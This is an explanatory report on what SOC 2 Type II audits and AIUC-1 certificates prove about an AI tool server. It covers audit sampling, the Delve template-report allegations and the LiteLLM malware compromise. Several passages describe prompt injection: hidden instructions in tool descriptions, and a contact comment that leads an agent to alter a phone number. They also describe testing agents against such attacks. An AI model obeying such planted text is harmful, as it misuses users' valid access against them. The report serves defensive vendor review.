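The vendor's management makes most of the decisions about scope, starting with the system to be examined. A SOC 2 examination generally covers a system that provides a service, while a SOC for Cybersecurity examination usually covers a whole organisation (Blanco and Best, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022, an appendix to a written statement published by the US Department of Labor). Management defines the system in a system description, which covers its infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures. METR's description, for example, includes the platform it runs its tests on, the tools for releasing new code and the storage of passwords and keys. It excludes developers' sandboxes and accounts outside the live system.

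The AICPA has nine criteria for a system description. One requires management to state its main promises to customers, and another to disclose certain security incidents, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). The AICPA prescribes no format, so descriptions vary in order and detail.

Management then chooses the categories, ideally based on what customers rely on the service for, and the period the report will cover. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023) covered six months, half the period covered by the 2025 report. A short period allows a new system's first report to be issued sooner, but the report draws on less evidence and may miss a control that operates once a year.

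Management next states which controls it uses to achieve the results described in the criteria, such as preventing unauthorized access. Many criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's promises to customers and the requirements that follow from those promises, from the law and from industry rules. The vendor therefore partly sets its own standard, and a vendor that promises less has less to meet. For example, if a vendor promises to delete the contents of tool calls after 30 days, that promise can become part of what the auditor measures the controls against.

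Finally, management decides how to treat subservice organisations, the suppliers whose controls the system depends on. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor examines them too. Under the carve-out method, management names the supplier and the types of controls it assumes the supplier has, and the auditor does not examine the supplier's controls. Few companies use the inclusive method, according to Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide for companies writing their descriptions.

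A carve-out can exclude a large part of the system from the examination. ANS Group lists only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as its primary infrastructure, and the examination excluded the services Azure provides. This is normal, since Microsoft has its own auditors, but a customer who wants evidence about the underlying machines also needs Microsoft's report.

### A description that omits the tool server

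Suppose the customer-records vendor has a Type II report for July 2025 to June 2026, with a favourable opinion and no failed tests. The system description covers "the customer-records web application, its production database and the staff who support them". The vendor launched its tool server during that period, in March 2026, but management left it out of the description.

The sales company can discover this in a few steps:

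1. It compares the name of the system on the report's title page with the product it plans to connect. "Web application" is a reason to keep looking.
2. It reads the part of the description on the system's boundaries, then searches the lists of software and infrastructure for the tool server. The server may appear under another name, such as "agent gateway", so the reviewer asks the vendor what its engineers call it.
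3. It asks where the tool server runs, where it stores login tokens and how new code reaches it. If the server uses a hosting company that the description does not mention, it is probably outside the scope.
4. It asks the vendor to confirm in writing whether the auditor's samples included changes to the tool server.

The auditor draws samples only from the system in the description. In this case, the auditor looked at changes to the web application and found an approval for each. The tool server was not part of that system, so the auditor would not have noticed if one engineer had released all its changes without review.

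Some of the tested controls still apply to the tool server. It reads from the production database, so the limits on staff access to that database protect the same contacts. Background checks and laptop encryption probably cover the engineers who built it. But the auditor did not examine how the server checks tokens, who can release its code or whether anyone monitors its calls.

The vendor can add the tool server to the description in its next report. If the next period runs to June 2027, that report will not appear until the second half of 2027. The sales company could ask for an earlier report, such as a Type I report on the tool server or a Type II report over a shorter period. Until a report covers the server, the company has to do its own check or rely on other evidence.

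### How the auditor tests

Once management has set the scope, the auditor studies the system, considers where the description or the controls could be wrong, and tests each control. The simplest test is to ask an employee. ANS Group's auditor, for example, asked the head of compliance who could put changes into the live system, then inspected the list of people with that ability. The list is better evidence because an employee may be mistaken or may describe the rule instead of the practice. According to the Journal of Accountancy, heavy reliance on asking employees is one sign of a rushed examination. Auditors in the journal also complain of template reports.

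The auditor's test depends on whether software or people carry out the control. If software applies a setting every time, the auditor needs to check only the setting and perhaps one example. The auditor tested ANS Group's email alerts for code changes this way. People can be inconsistent, so for a control they carry out, the auditor samples the occasions when it should have operated. To test the approval of changes, for example, the auditor would get a list of all changes in the period, select some, and look for an approval dated before each release.

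According to the accounting firm Linford & Co., sample size depends on how many items there are, how much harm a failure could do and how many failures the auditor would accept. ANS Group's auditor sampled 25 employees for one control. For the approval of changes, the report mentions only "a sample" of change tickets, so a customer has to ask for the number to judge how strong that evidence is.

### What a clean sample of 25 can miss

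Suppose the customer-records vendor's approval control fails in 5% of cases, so that one change in twenty goes live without a second programmer's approval. The auditor picks 25 changes at random. Each has a 95% chance of being properly approved, so the chance that all 25 are is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 and so on, 25 times:

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

The auditor has a 28% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the report would record "No exceptions noted" for a control that fails regularly. If the vendor made 400 changes in the year, about 20 of them had no approval, and any of those could have altered what `send_email` does with a message.

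If a control fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the auditor samples *n* of them, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a sample of 25, this chance falls quickly as *p* rises.

| Actual failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure in 25 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

A sample of 25 with no failures is good evidence that a control fails less than 20% of the time, but weak evidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. The auditor would need a sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the control fails 5% of the time.

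The formula assumes a random selection from a large number of changes. If the vendor made only 100 changes and five lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 23% chance of missing all five. If the vendor chose the 25 changes itself, or left emergency changes off the list, the calculation would no longer apply, and the chance of missing the unapproved changes could be much higher.

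### Exceptions and the four opinions

An exception occurs when the auditor finds that a control did not work as management described. For example, ANS Group requires employees to acknowledge the staff handbook and code of conduct every year, but none of the 25 employees the auditor sampled had done so.

Management responded that it requests the acknowledgement as part of yearly staff reviews, and that "gaps often occur due to sickness and maternity". Such absences can hardly explain the result, and the control seems not to have been working at all. Even if half the workforce had missed the acknowledgement, the chance that 25 employees picked at random had all missed it would be about one in 34 million.

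The auditor's opinion was still favourable. One forgotten signature a year does not expose a server, and ANS Group has other controls on conduct, such as requiring new employees to sign for the handbook on their first day. A customer might reasonably ignore this exception, but should not ignore the same result in a test of whether former employees' access was removed.

The auditor can reach four kinds of opinion:

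- An unqualified opinion means that the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. The report can still contain exceptions.
- A qualified opinion means that this is true except in a particular area, which the auditor names. The problem can be in the description, the design of the controls or their operation, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination*.
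- An adverse opinion means that the failures are so widespread that the controls as a whole did not meet the criteria.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion, for example because the vendor could not produce its records of changes.

The audit firm CertPro writes in *Common SOC 2 Audit Exceptions and How to Avoid Them* that the great majority of reports, including those with exceptions, carry an unqualified opinion. An unqualified opinion therefore does little to distinguish vendors, whose differences appear in the details of their reports.

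### Reading the report

ANS Group's 2025 report has five parts, which is a common arrangement, although the order varies.

| Part | Written by | What the sales company should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Management's assertion | The vendor | The system's name and the period |
| Auditor's report | The accountant | The type of opinion, and what the auditor did not examine |
| System description | The vendor | The boundaries, the suppliers and the customer's own duties |
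| Controls, tests and results | The vendor states the controls, and the accountant adds the tests and results | Exceptions, sample sizes and tests that consist only of asking |
| Other information | The vendor | Responses to exceptions, which the auditor has not checked |

The tests take up about 125 of the 145 numbered pages. A reader with little time could read the boundaries and exceptions first, then the tests under CC6 and CC8.

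The system description also lists complementary user entity controls, which management assumes the customer operates. For the customer-records service, the list might require customers to remove the accounts of people who leave, give `update_contact` only to staff who need it, and report stolen tokens. ANS Group's auditor did not examine any such controls, and the favourable opinion holds only if customers carried them out. If a salesperson leaves and nobody at the sales company closes her account, her agent could continue to read the contacts even if every control at the vendor worked as described. The reviewer should therefore assign each item on the list to a named person.

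### After the period ends

A Type II report covers a period that ends before the report is issued. ANS Group's examination period ended on 31 July 2025, and the auditor signed the report on 13 October, 74 days later. A customer reading it the following June would have no audited evidence about the previous ten months.

Vendors usually cover such gaps with a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, in which management states that its controls have not changed materially since the period ended or describes what has changed. These letters usually cover about three months. The auditor does not test the claims or sign the letter.

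The customer-records vendor might send a bridge letter for July to September 2026 along with its report. The letter would extend management's claims about the web application, but it would not bring the tool server into scope. The sales company could ask the vendor to add a statement of who has been able to change the tool server since March and whether it has had any incidents. No auditor would have checked this statement, but it would give the company a specific written claim to hold the vendor to.

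## What a SOC 2 Type II report proves about a tool server

A favourable SOC 2 Type II report lets a customer shorten some of the eleven checks but not others. How much work it saves depends largely on whether its system description includes the tool server. The table covers the customer-records vendor, on the assumption that a competent auditor examined it, and adds two risks outside the eleven checks.

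| Check | Evidence from any report on the vendor | Further evidence if the tool server is in scope | What the customer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and API | The company's name and the service it runs | The vendor runs the server, and on whose machines | Whether the address it was given belongs to the vendor |
| Login and tokens | How staff log in | Controls on who can call the server and where it stores tokens | Whether the server refuses a token issued for another service |
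| Scopes | Staff have only the access their jobs require | The server's own database account has limits too | Whether the consent screen requests more than the tools need |
| Reading and writing | None | Someone approved each change to the tools | Whether `search_contacts` only reads, and whether the agent should have `send_email` at all |
| Descriptions | None | Someone approved each change to the text, if the vendor treats it as code | Whether the text contains hidden instructions |
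| Input validation | None | Programmers review and test the server's code | Whether search text can alter the database query |
| Code and components | The vendor looks for known flaws in its main product | It also looks for them in the server | Whether today's version has a flaw |
| Retention and sharing | How the vendor disposes of records, if the report includes confidentiality | How it disposes of the contents of calls | Which data the model puts into its calls |
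| Isolation | Limits on staff access to the shared database | Controls that keep customers' calls apart | Whether one trial account can read another's contacts |
| Logs | The vendor monitors its main systems | It monitors tool calls | What led the model to make a call |
| Incident contact | The vendor has an incident procedure and follows it | The procedure covers the server | Whether anyone answers a test message |
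| Combinations with other servers | None | None | Everything |
| Changes after the period | None | None | Everything |

### Risks outside the examination

An auditor checks whether a vendor does what it has promised to do, and a tool can work as promised and still be dangerous. For example, `send_email` sends any message the model writes to any contact the model picks. An auditor who tested it would find that it works as the vendor intended. The sales company has to decide whether an agent should have that much power.

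Adding the processing integrity category would change little. The auditor would then check whether `update_contact` makes only authorized changes. But if an agent follows an instruction hidden in a contact's comments and changes a phone number, it calls the tool with the salesperson's valid token, so the vendor records the change as authorized.

A report can offer some indirect protection against poisoned descriptions. If the vendor keeps its tool descriptions with its code and requires a second programmer to approve every change, a single rogue engineer will find it harder to slip in a hidden instruction. However, reviewers mostly look for bugs, so they may approve an instruction to prefer this tool over others, which the company may even want. Some vendors might also keep the descriptions in a settings page that marketing staff can edit without a software release, so the approval rule may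 not apply.

A SOC 2 Type II report doesn't cover unsafe combinations of tool servers because the auditor examines only one company. The sales company's agent uses one vendor's server to read customer contacts and another's to read web pages, but neither vendor's auditor knows that the agent also uses the other server.

### The case for requiring a report

The main argument for a SOC 2 Type II report is that an independent auditor examined the vendor's internal practices over several months. The sales company's own tests last a few days and show only how the server responds. A vendor could tidy up for such a test, but would find it harder to fake a year of approvals, access lists and incident records for an auditor who asks to see them.

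Staff access is the best example of what a SOC 2 Type II report can cover and a test of the tool server can't. Suppose an engineer leaves the vendor in January and her password for the contact database still works in June. She could copy every contact without using the tool server, so no test of `search_contacts` would reveal the problem. An auditor can sample the people who left during the audit period and compare each person's last day with the date the vendor closed their accounts. Similarly, a customer can send a test message, but only someone with access to the vendor's records can see how the vendor handled last autumn's alerts.

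A report also saves effort for both vendors and customers. The vendor goes through one examination instead of answering a different questionnaire from each customer. A customer with fifty vendors can look up the same criteria in every report, although the results are only roughly comparable because the reports differ in scope.

The auditor can also be held responsible for the report. Jeff Cook, an auditor at Fortreum, told the Journal of Accountancy that firms that don't follow the standards should be reported to their state board of accountancy. A salesperson who fills in a security questionnaire has no professional licence at risk. The examination may also be useful even if no customer reads the report. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said that companies that care about customer data treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve.

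### The case against

The cost falls hardest on small developers. A customer of the compliance-software company Delve, writing as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, was first offered SOC 2 for $15,000. When the customer threatened to go to a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and added a second standard and a 200-hour penetration test. These prices are a poor guide to what a careful examination costs, because Delve advertised its speed and its reports are now in dispute. Companies also have to do internal work, which Delve's sales staff promised to cut from hundreds of hours to ten.

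Many tool servers come from one or two programmers who publish them for free. They have no staff for an auditor to vet, and often no hosted service to examine, because the program runs on the user's computer. For such a server, a customer can get better evidence by reading the code and pinning the version. If an employer required a SOC 2 report for every server, its staff would be limited to servers from larger companies, which are not necessarily better built.

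A vendor can also meet the requirement without making the tool server any safer. If the rule says only "must have SOC 2", a report on the vendor's web application alone satisfies it. Even when the report covers the server, the examination has little bearing on the code. A developer at a well-run company can write a faulty token check, and the company can approve, test and release it while following all of its controls.

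Another objection is that buyers who demand the report create a market for the cheapest version of it. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an illuminated truck that the compliance company Scytale sent around New York during the city's technology week in June 2026. Its message, aimed at founders whose prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2, was about lost sales. A startup that needs a report to close a deal this month has little reason to pay for an auditor who might find problems.

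These objections count more against requiring a report from every vendor than against the report itself. The customer-records vendor runs a hosted service that keeps many companies' contacts, so an auditor can test its safeguards against some of the failures most likely to hurt its customers. The sales company can reasonably require a report from this vendor, and a written promise to include the tool server in the next one. It makes little sense to require a report from a volunteer whose local program converts dates. For a small hosted service, the company might accept an outside security test of the server and give the server only invented or public data until a report exists.

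### Questions to put to a report

Once the reviewer has confirmed that the tool server is in scope, these questions help them judge how strong the report is as evidence about the server. The vendor should answer any that the report leaves unanswered.

- How much of the period does the evidence on the server cover? If the vendor launched it in March, a report for the year to June contains at most four months of evidence about it.
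- Do any controls concern tokens, tool descriptions or calls from agents? If the description names the server but every control is about the website, the auditor probably tested little that is specific to the server.
- Who can change a tool description, and did the auditor's sample include such a change?
- Which controls could the auditor not test, and why? If nobody left the company during the period, the auditor had no departures to sample. The report then contains no evidence that offboarding works, even though it records no exception.
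- Could any of the exceptions have exposed contacts or tokens, and what has the vendor done about them since?
- Does the report fit this company? Linton suggests asking whether the controls reflect the risks of the industry and whether the tests suit the controls. A report on a customer-records service that never mentions separating one customer from another looks like a template.
- Which tools, permissions and suppliers has the vendor added since the period ended?

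### The allegations against Delve

These questions are useful only if an auditor carried out the tests in the report. DeepDelver alleged in a March 2026 article that auditors had not done this for hundreds of companies.

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations, and it introduces them to auditors. Investors valued it at $300 million in July 2025, according to Analytics Drift (2026). A few months later, a few hundred of its customers received an email claiming that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver, who worked for one of these customers, compared notes with people at other customers and published the results on 18 March.

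Of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 allegedly had text that was 99.8% identical, a figure that Analytics Drift repeats. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a small site that summarized the allegations, all 259 Type II reports in the leak had the same "unable to test" conclusions for the same categories of controls.

An auditor may properly write this when a control had no occasion to operate, for instance because the company had no security incidents. That is believable for one small startup, but if each of the 259 companies had a 90% chance of an incident-free period, the chance that all of them did would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. If the figures are right, the conclusions almost certainly came from a shared text rather than 259 separate examinations.

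DeepDelver also describes what it was like to be a customer. Delve's software came with pre-filled forms, including ten standard risks, three security incidents for a simulation exercise, and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. One ready-made policy stated that the company managed its laptops with central software, but the actual process was to upload a screenshot of each Mac's firewall settings. The customer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work. The page included a penetration test, although the company only ever ran an automated scan.

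DeepDelver's company adopted the policies knowing they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. A SOC 2 report depends on honest management and a careful auditor, and in DeepDelver's account both safeguards failed at that company.

DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that two audit firms signed reports that Delve had written. Those firms supposedly handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes a related claim, that someone drafted the audit conclusions before the observation periods had ended, when no auditor could yet know whether the controls would work for the whole period.

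### Delve's denial

Delve rejects the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company says it doesn't issue reports. It says it collects information from the customer and gives the evidence to licensed auditors, who test the controls and issue the final reports. According to Delve, customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network, whose members also work with other compliance platforms. Delve describes the board minutes and policies as templates that customers are responsible for correcting.

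It says the text is nearly identical because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on the published criteria, so reports will overlap in structure and language. This is a reasonable explanation for part of a report. If two startups both require a second programmer to approve changes, there is no reason for their reports to word the control differently.

The explanation is weaker for the parts of a report that should depend on the company. Two companies have different systems, suppliers and staff, so an auditor will normally draw different samples and find different faults. A shared list of controls doesn't explain why 259 examinations would reach the same conclusions. Delve also says customers receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls. That is harmless if the draft contains only the system description and the list of controls, which management has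 to write anyway. It would be a serious problem if the draft already contained test results, as DeepDelver alleges.

Delve later changed its tone. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He apologized to customers for the inconvenience and offered all active ones a free new audit and penetration test. Delve was also removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work.

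Kaushik did not concede fraud. He believes that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign, with fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. That may be true, but it does little to discredit the leaked material, since stolen documents can be genuine. Kaushik himself identifies the spreadsheet that went to customers as Delve's own audit-tracking spreadsheet.

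### Consequences for Delve and its customers

By 9 April 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its company directory, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Delve also became a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. According to a Business Insider report reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, the complaint cites a "whistleblower" who exposed misconduct at Delve, so it adds little independent evidence about the reports. The plaintiffs filed it in April in a federal court in northern Texas, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. There appears to be no public report of a ruling, and the allegations remain unproven.

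Large customers seem to have accepted the disputed documents without noticing anything wrong. Corporate Compliance Insights mentions some large technology companies among them, and at least one publicly listed company that reportedly advertised its SOC 2 status to investors based on a Delve report. Each report looked ordinary on its own, and the repetition became visible only when someone compared hundreds of them.

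A company that used Delve may still be secure. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), published by the software company Scape two days after the allegations, says that Scape's security controls exist independently of Delve. This is a fair point, because an unreliable report is not evidence that the controls are missing. But until another auditor examines the controls, customers have only Scape's word for them. If the customer-records vendor had a report from one of the disputed firms, the sales company should treat the vendor as having no report and ask when a new examination will finish.

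### The compromise of LiteLLM

A week after DeepDelver's article, attackers compromised one of Delve's customers, the makers of LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers use many companies' AI models through a single interface. The makers also sell a version for businesses, and their website advertised that they had passed SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. They had obtained both through Delve, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). Anyone could see the two badges on the website, but TechInformed found that the reports were available only to customers on the business plan, on request.

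A version of LiteLLM's package released in March 2026 contained malware. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that the malware collected login details from the computers it reached and used them to get into further systems. It was discovered partly by luck, because a bug in the malware shut down the computer of a user named McMahon after he downloaded the package. He investigated and found the malicious code, probably within hours of the release, according to TechCrunch.

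The attack reportedly affected thousands of companies in a few hours, including the recruitment company Mercor. Attackers took sensitive personal information, Meta paused its work with Mercor, and at least four class actions followed, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. The lawsuit that names Delve is about this breach and also names LiteLLM's maker.

A tool server can contain programs like LiteLLM that its customers can't see. If the customer-records vendor had used the package and installed the compromised version, the malware could have stolen the tokens the server uses to access the sales company's contacts. Pinning the tool descriptions would not have revealed the theft.

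On 30 March, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat both examinations with Vanta, another compliance platform. He wrote that it was also looking for independent auditors to "validate and verify" its security. The announcement did not mention Delve. In a later, undated post, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, LiteLLM announced that the new report was ready and that an independent auditor had validated it.

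A customer who requests the new report should first check what period it covers. If the period began after March 2026, the auditor did not test how the company handled the compromise. If it includes March, the customer can see whether management disclosed the incident in the system description and whether the auditor tested the company's response.

### Whether a sound report would have helped

A sound report would probably not have prevented the compromise. The attackers are thought to have got in through Trivy, an open-source scanner for known security flaws in software. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system, which automatically turns source code into a release. According to the software vendor TierZero, LiteLLM had not restricted the build to a specific version of Trivy, so an altered copy could enter without anyone at the company choosing it. Software running in a build system can often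 read the keys used to publish releases.

The SOC 2 criterion on change management does not specifically require a company to pin the version of every tool in its build system. LiteLLM could have passed a rigorous test of every control its management listed while Trivy, its vulnerability scanner, continued to update itself. Scanning for known flaws is a common way to meet the criteria, so an auditor might well have counted Trivy in the company's favour. The system description might also have covered only the paid service and left out the free package.

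A careful examination could still have reduced the risk. An auditor might have asked who could publish a release, and the company might then have required a second person to approve each one, so a stolen key alone might not have been enough to carry out the attack. But the auditor would have had to ask about that control, and the company would have had to choose a version of it that stopped this attack.

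More specific measures had a better chance of preventing or detecting the attack. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a version it had checked, the altered copy would not have entered the build. Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version would not have received the bad release. TierZero recommends watching logs and network traffic for unusual behavior, which could have revealed the theft while it was happening. It also considers LiteLLM's certification in 60 days a warning sign, because the process normally takes six to twelve months.

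The compromise therefore provides little evidence about whether Delve's reports were false, because the same attack could have succeeded against a company with an honest auditor. A false report does harm in other ways, for example by leading a customer to believe that someone has tested the removal of former employees' access when nobody has.

### The accountants' response

Auditors had complained about template reports before the Delve affair. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026 that one could compare any five reports from some firms and find that only the client's logo differed. In May, the AICPA issued an alert telling its peer reviewers to compare reports in this way.

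In the accounting profession's peer review system, an outside accountant periodically examines a sample of a firm's client engagements and judges whether they met professional standards. For SOC 2, a reviewer might have looked at a single file. The alert described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) warns that this is often not enough. A reviewer who sees only one client's file may not notice that the firm used the same template for others.

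Under the new guidance, the review works roughly as follows:

1. The reviewer finds out which compliance platforms the firm uses and what relationship it has with them, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client.
2. If the timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer selects several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, led by different partners.
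3. The reviewer compares the reports with one another and with those from the year before. Identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes or tests suggest that the firm did not consider each client's own risks.
4. If the work departs from professional standards in material respects, the reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming".

A nonconforming engagement makes a deficiency in the firm's peer review report more likely. The firm may then have to revise its system of quality management or pay an outsider to review its completed work. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases a specialist re-examines the peer reviewer's conclusions, under a programme dating from the mid-2010s.

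These measures directly address the pattern in the Delve allegations. A reviewer who compares five of a firm's reports should notice if they all have the same "unable to test" conclusions. The comparison is less likely to catch a firm that varies its wording but does no real testing, unless the reviewer also examines the evidence in the files.

Peer review also comes too late for many customers, because the reviewer looks at finished reports that customers may have relied on for months. A poor result affects the audit firm, but the sales company might never hear of it unless it asks. The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality. That would help buyers choose between firms, though they would have to check the badge too.

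### Checking the auditor

A customer can do some of this work itself before relying on a report. The sales company could look up the customer-records vendor's audit firm in the public register of the state that licensed the firm, then use the contact details listed there to confirm that the firm issued the report. This takes a few minutes and would expose a forged report, but it wouldn't reveal a careless audit.

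The Journal of Accountancy advises companies hiring an auditor to ask about the firm's size and capacity, experience, peer review results and how it stays independent. A customer can later ask the vendor the same questions about its auditor. It can also compare the number of reports the firm signs in a year with the size of its staff. If six accountants sign 1,200 reports a year, each report gets little more than one person's working day, assuming about 220 working days a year. That is not enough time to study a system, draw samples and test dozens of controls, even with good software collecting the evidence.

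A platform that connects to a vendor's systems can give the auditor a complete list of changes, where the auditor might otherwise have received a folder of screenshots. Using such software doesn't alone make a report suspect, but the sales company should ask who wrote the tests and the conclusions, who recommended the auditor, and whether the platform promised a favourable result. According to the journal, such a promise can put the auditor's independence in doubt.

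Dates are another useful check. A six-month report needs six months of records, so a vendor that had no change-approval system until May cannot have a genuine six-month report on it in July. A vendor can get a report quickly if it already had the controls and kept the records, but it should then be able to show records from before its contract with the platform.

The sales company can also compare reports by the same auditor, as the peer reviewers did. It probably holds SOC 2 reports from several vendors, and two or three may share an auditor. Matching lists of controls are normal, but if the risk assessments, sample sizes and untested controls also match, the company should ask the auditor to explain and, in the meantime, do its own checks as if it had no report.

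## Certificates written for AI agents and the proposed SOC 2 criteria

Even a careful auditor's SOC 2 report leaves out the risks specific to AI agents. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 certificate to cover these risks, which include prompt injection and unauthorized actions. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria that come with guidance on AI. Either could eventually help someone decide whether to approve a tool server, though less than a reader would expect from their names.

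### What AIUC-1 certifies

AIUC-1 certifies an AI agent, so the certificate normally belongs to the agent's vendor. Fieldguide (2026) obtained it for its Field Agents, which work on audits for accounting firms. KPMG (2026), one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained it for a single AI platform, aIQ Capture. Bramwell (2026) reported that the finance software company BlackLine followed in November. All three announced that they were the first in their category to obtain it, a sign of how new the certificate is.

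A tool server is not an agent, so the certificate is most useful to the sales company if the maker of its AI assistant holds one. That certificate would be evidence that the assistant limits and records its tool calls, but not that `search_contacts` returns only the right customer's records. If the customer-records vendor holds a certificate, it probably covers an agent the vendor also sells, such as a support chatbot, so the sales company should ask which product the auditor examined.

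The scope of an AIUC-1 certificate may be vague. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", according to the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides what counts as an agent and which tools and data flows to include. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the scope names the specific agent, tools and model versions, because a scope that refers only to "the agent" usually leaves out what the customer will use.

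AIUC itself favours a wide boundary for assessments. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that banks assess an agent together with its prompts, tools, permissions and connected systems, and do a new, targeted assessment when any of these changes materially. These are suggestions for banks, not AIUC-1 rules, but the reasoning also applies to the sales company. Once the company connects the customer-records server, a certified assistant can read private contacts and send email, which it may not have been able to do when AIUC tested it.

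### The controls on tool calls

AIUC-1 has about 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. AIUC revises them every quarter, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, so a certificate means little unless the reader knows which version it covers. The January 2026 version had 49 controls, according to the copy in LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*.

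The controls on tool calls are the most relevant to a tool server. AIUC's example is an agent that might issue a refund without authority, and the table's example is an assistant that uses `send_email`.

| Control | Subject | What it could mean for `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Authorization and validation | The assistant can call the tool only if someone has approved it, and software checks the inputs |
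| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | The assistant can send at most 20 messages an hour |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log shows each message, its recipient and the user |
| D003.4 | Human approval | The salesperson confirms each message |
| D004.1 | Independent test of tool calls | A tester tries to make the assistant email the wrong person or fetch restricted records |

Human approval is a supplemental control, which a company can leave out. A certified assistant may therefore send email without human approval, and the sales company has to check whether approval is required.

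The revision for the second quarter of 2026 focused more on MCP. The website MCP Shield lists D003.1 and D003.3 among the affected controls. According to the site, the revision also made monitoring of third-party access (E009) mandatory, since an agent may connect to new MCP servers while it is running. Under two further controls, A003.3 and A003.4, an agent should be able to prove its identity cryptographically and should receive permissions only when it needs them. With such proof, the customer-records server could check which agent was calling as well as which user had logged in. A buyer should confirm these details in AIUC's own text, because MCP Shield doesn't identify its authors.

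All these controls apply to the agent's side of the connection. If the assistant's maker monitors third-party access well, it might notice the customer-records server requesting more data than usual, but it could not see the vendor's staff copying the contact database. The sales company should also ask whether the monitoring covers servers that customers add themselves, or only those that come with the assistant.

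### Who tests the agent

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, describes an assessment that takes most companies four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to include, usually starting with those that could do the most harm. AIUC's staff then look for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, and help close them. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report. According to Sensiba, the evidence includes code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

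The main advantage of these certificates over SOC 2 is the technical tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. KPMG's platform went through more than 900 tests, including tests for prompt injection, false statements and harmful content. If an agent withstands 300 varied attempts at prompt injection, its failure rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of withstanding them all (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

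An attacker can look for an attack that works, rather than picking one at random, and then reuse it in enquiry forms across the internet. The test result also depends on which tools the agent had during the test, and a successful attack does far more damage once the agent can use `send_email`.

Certain safety and society controls get less testing because, as Zeltser notes, a company can satisfy them with documents alone. He also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

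### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates, and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor chooses the auditor, as it does for SOC 2. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares it to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

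AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. An ordinary SOC 2 auditor has no incentive quite like this. But the incentive works only where AIUC has insured the agent and the policy covers the harm. If a certified assistant leaked the sales company's contacts and its maker had no such policy, AIUC would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. An insurer can also charge more for a risky agent instead of refusing to certify it.

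Well-known organisations now promote AIUC-1, but they also have an interest in it. The British standards company BSI markets the certification in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries in its public registry of security information. The trustmark shows the same certificate again, so it should not count as further evidence.

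### The joint assurance with the AICPA

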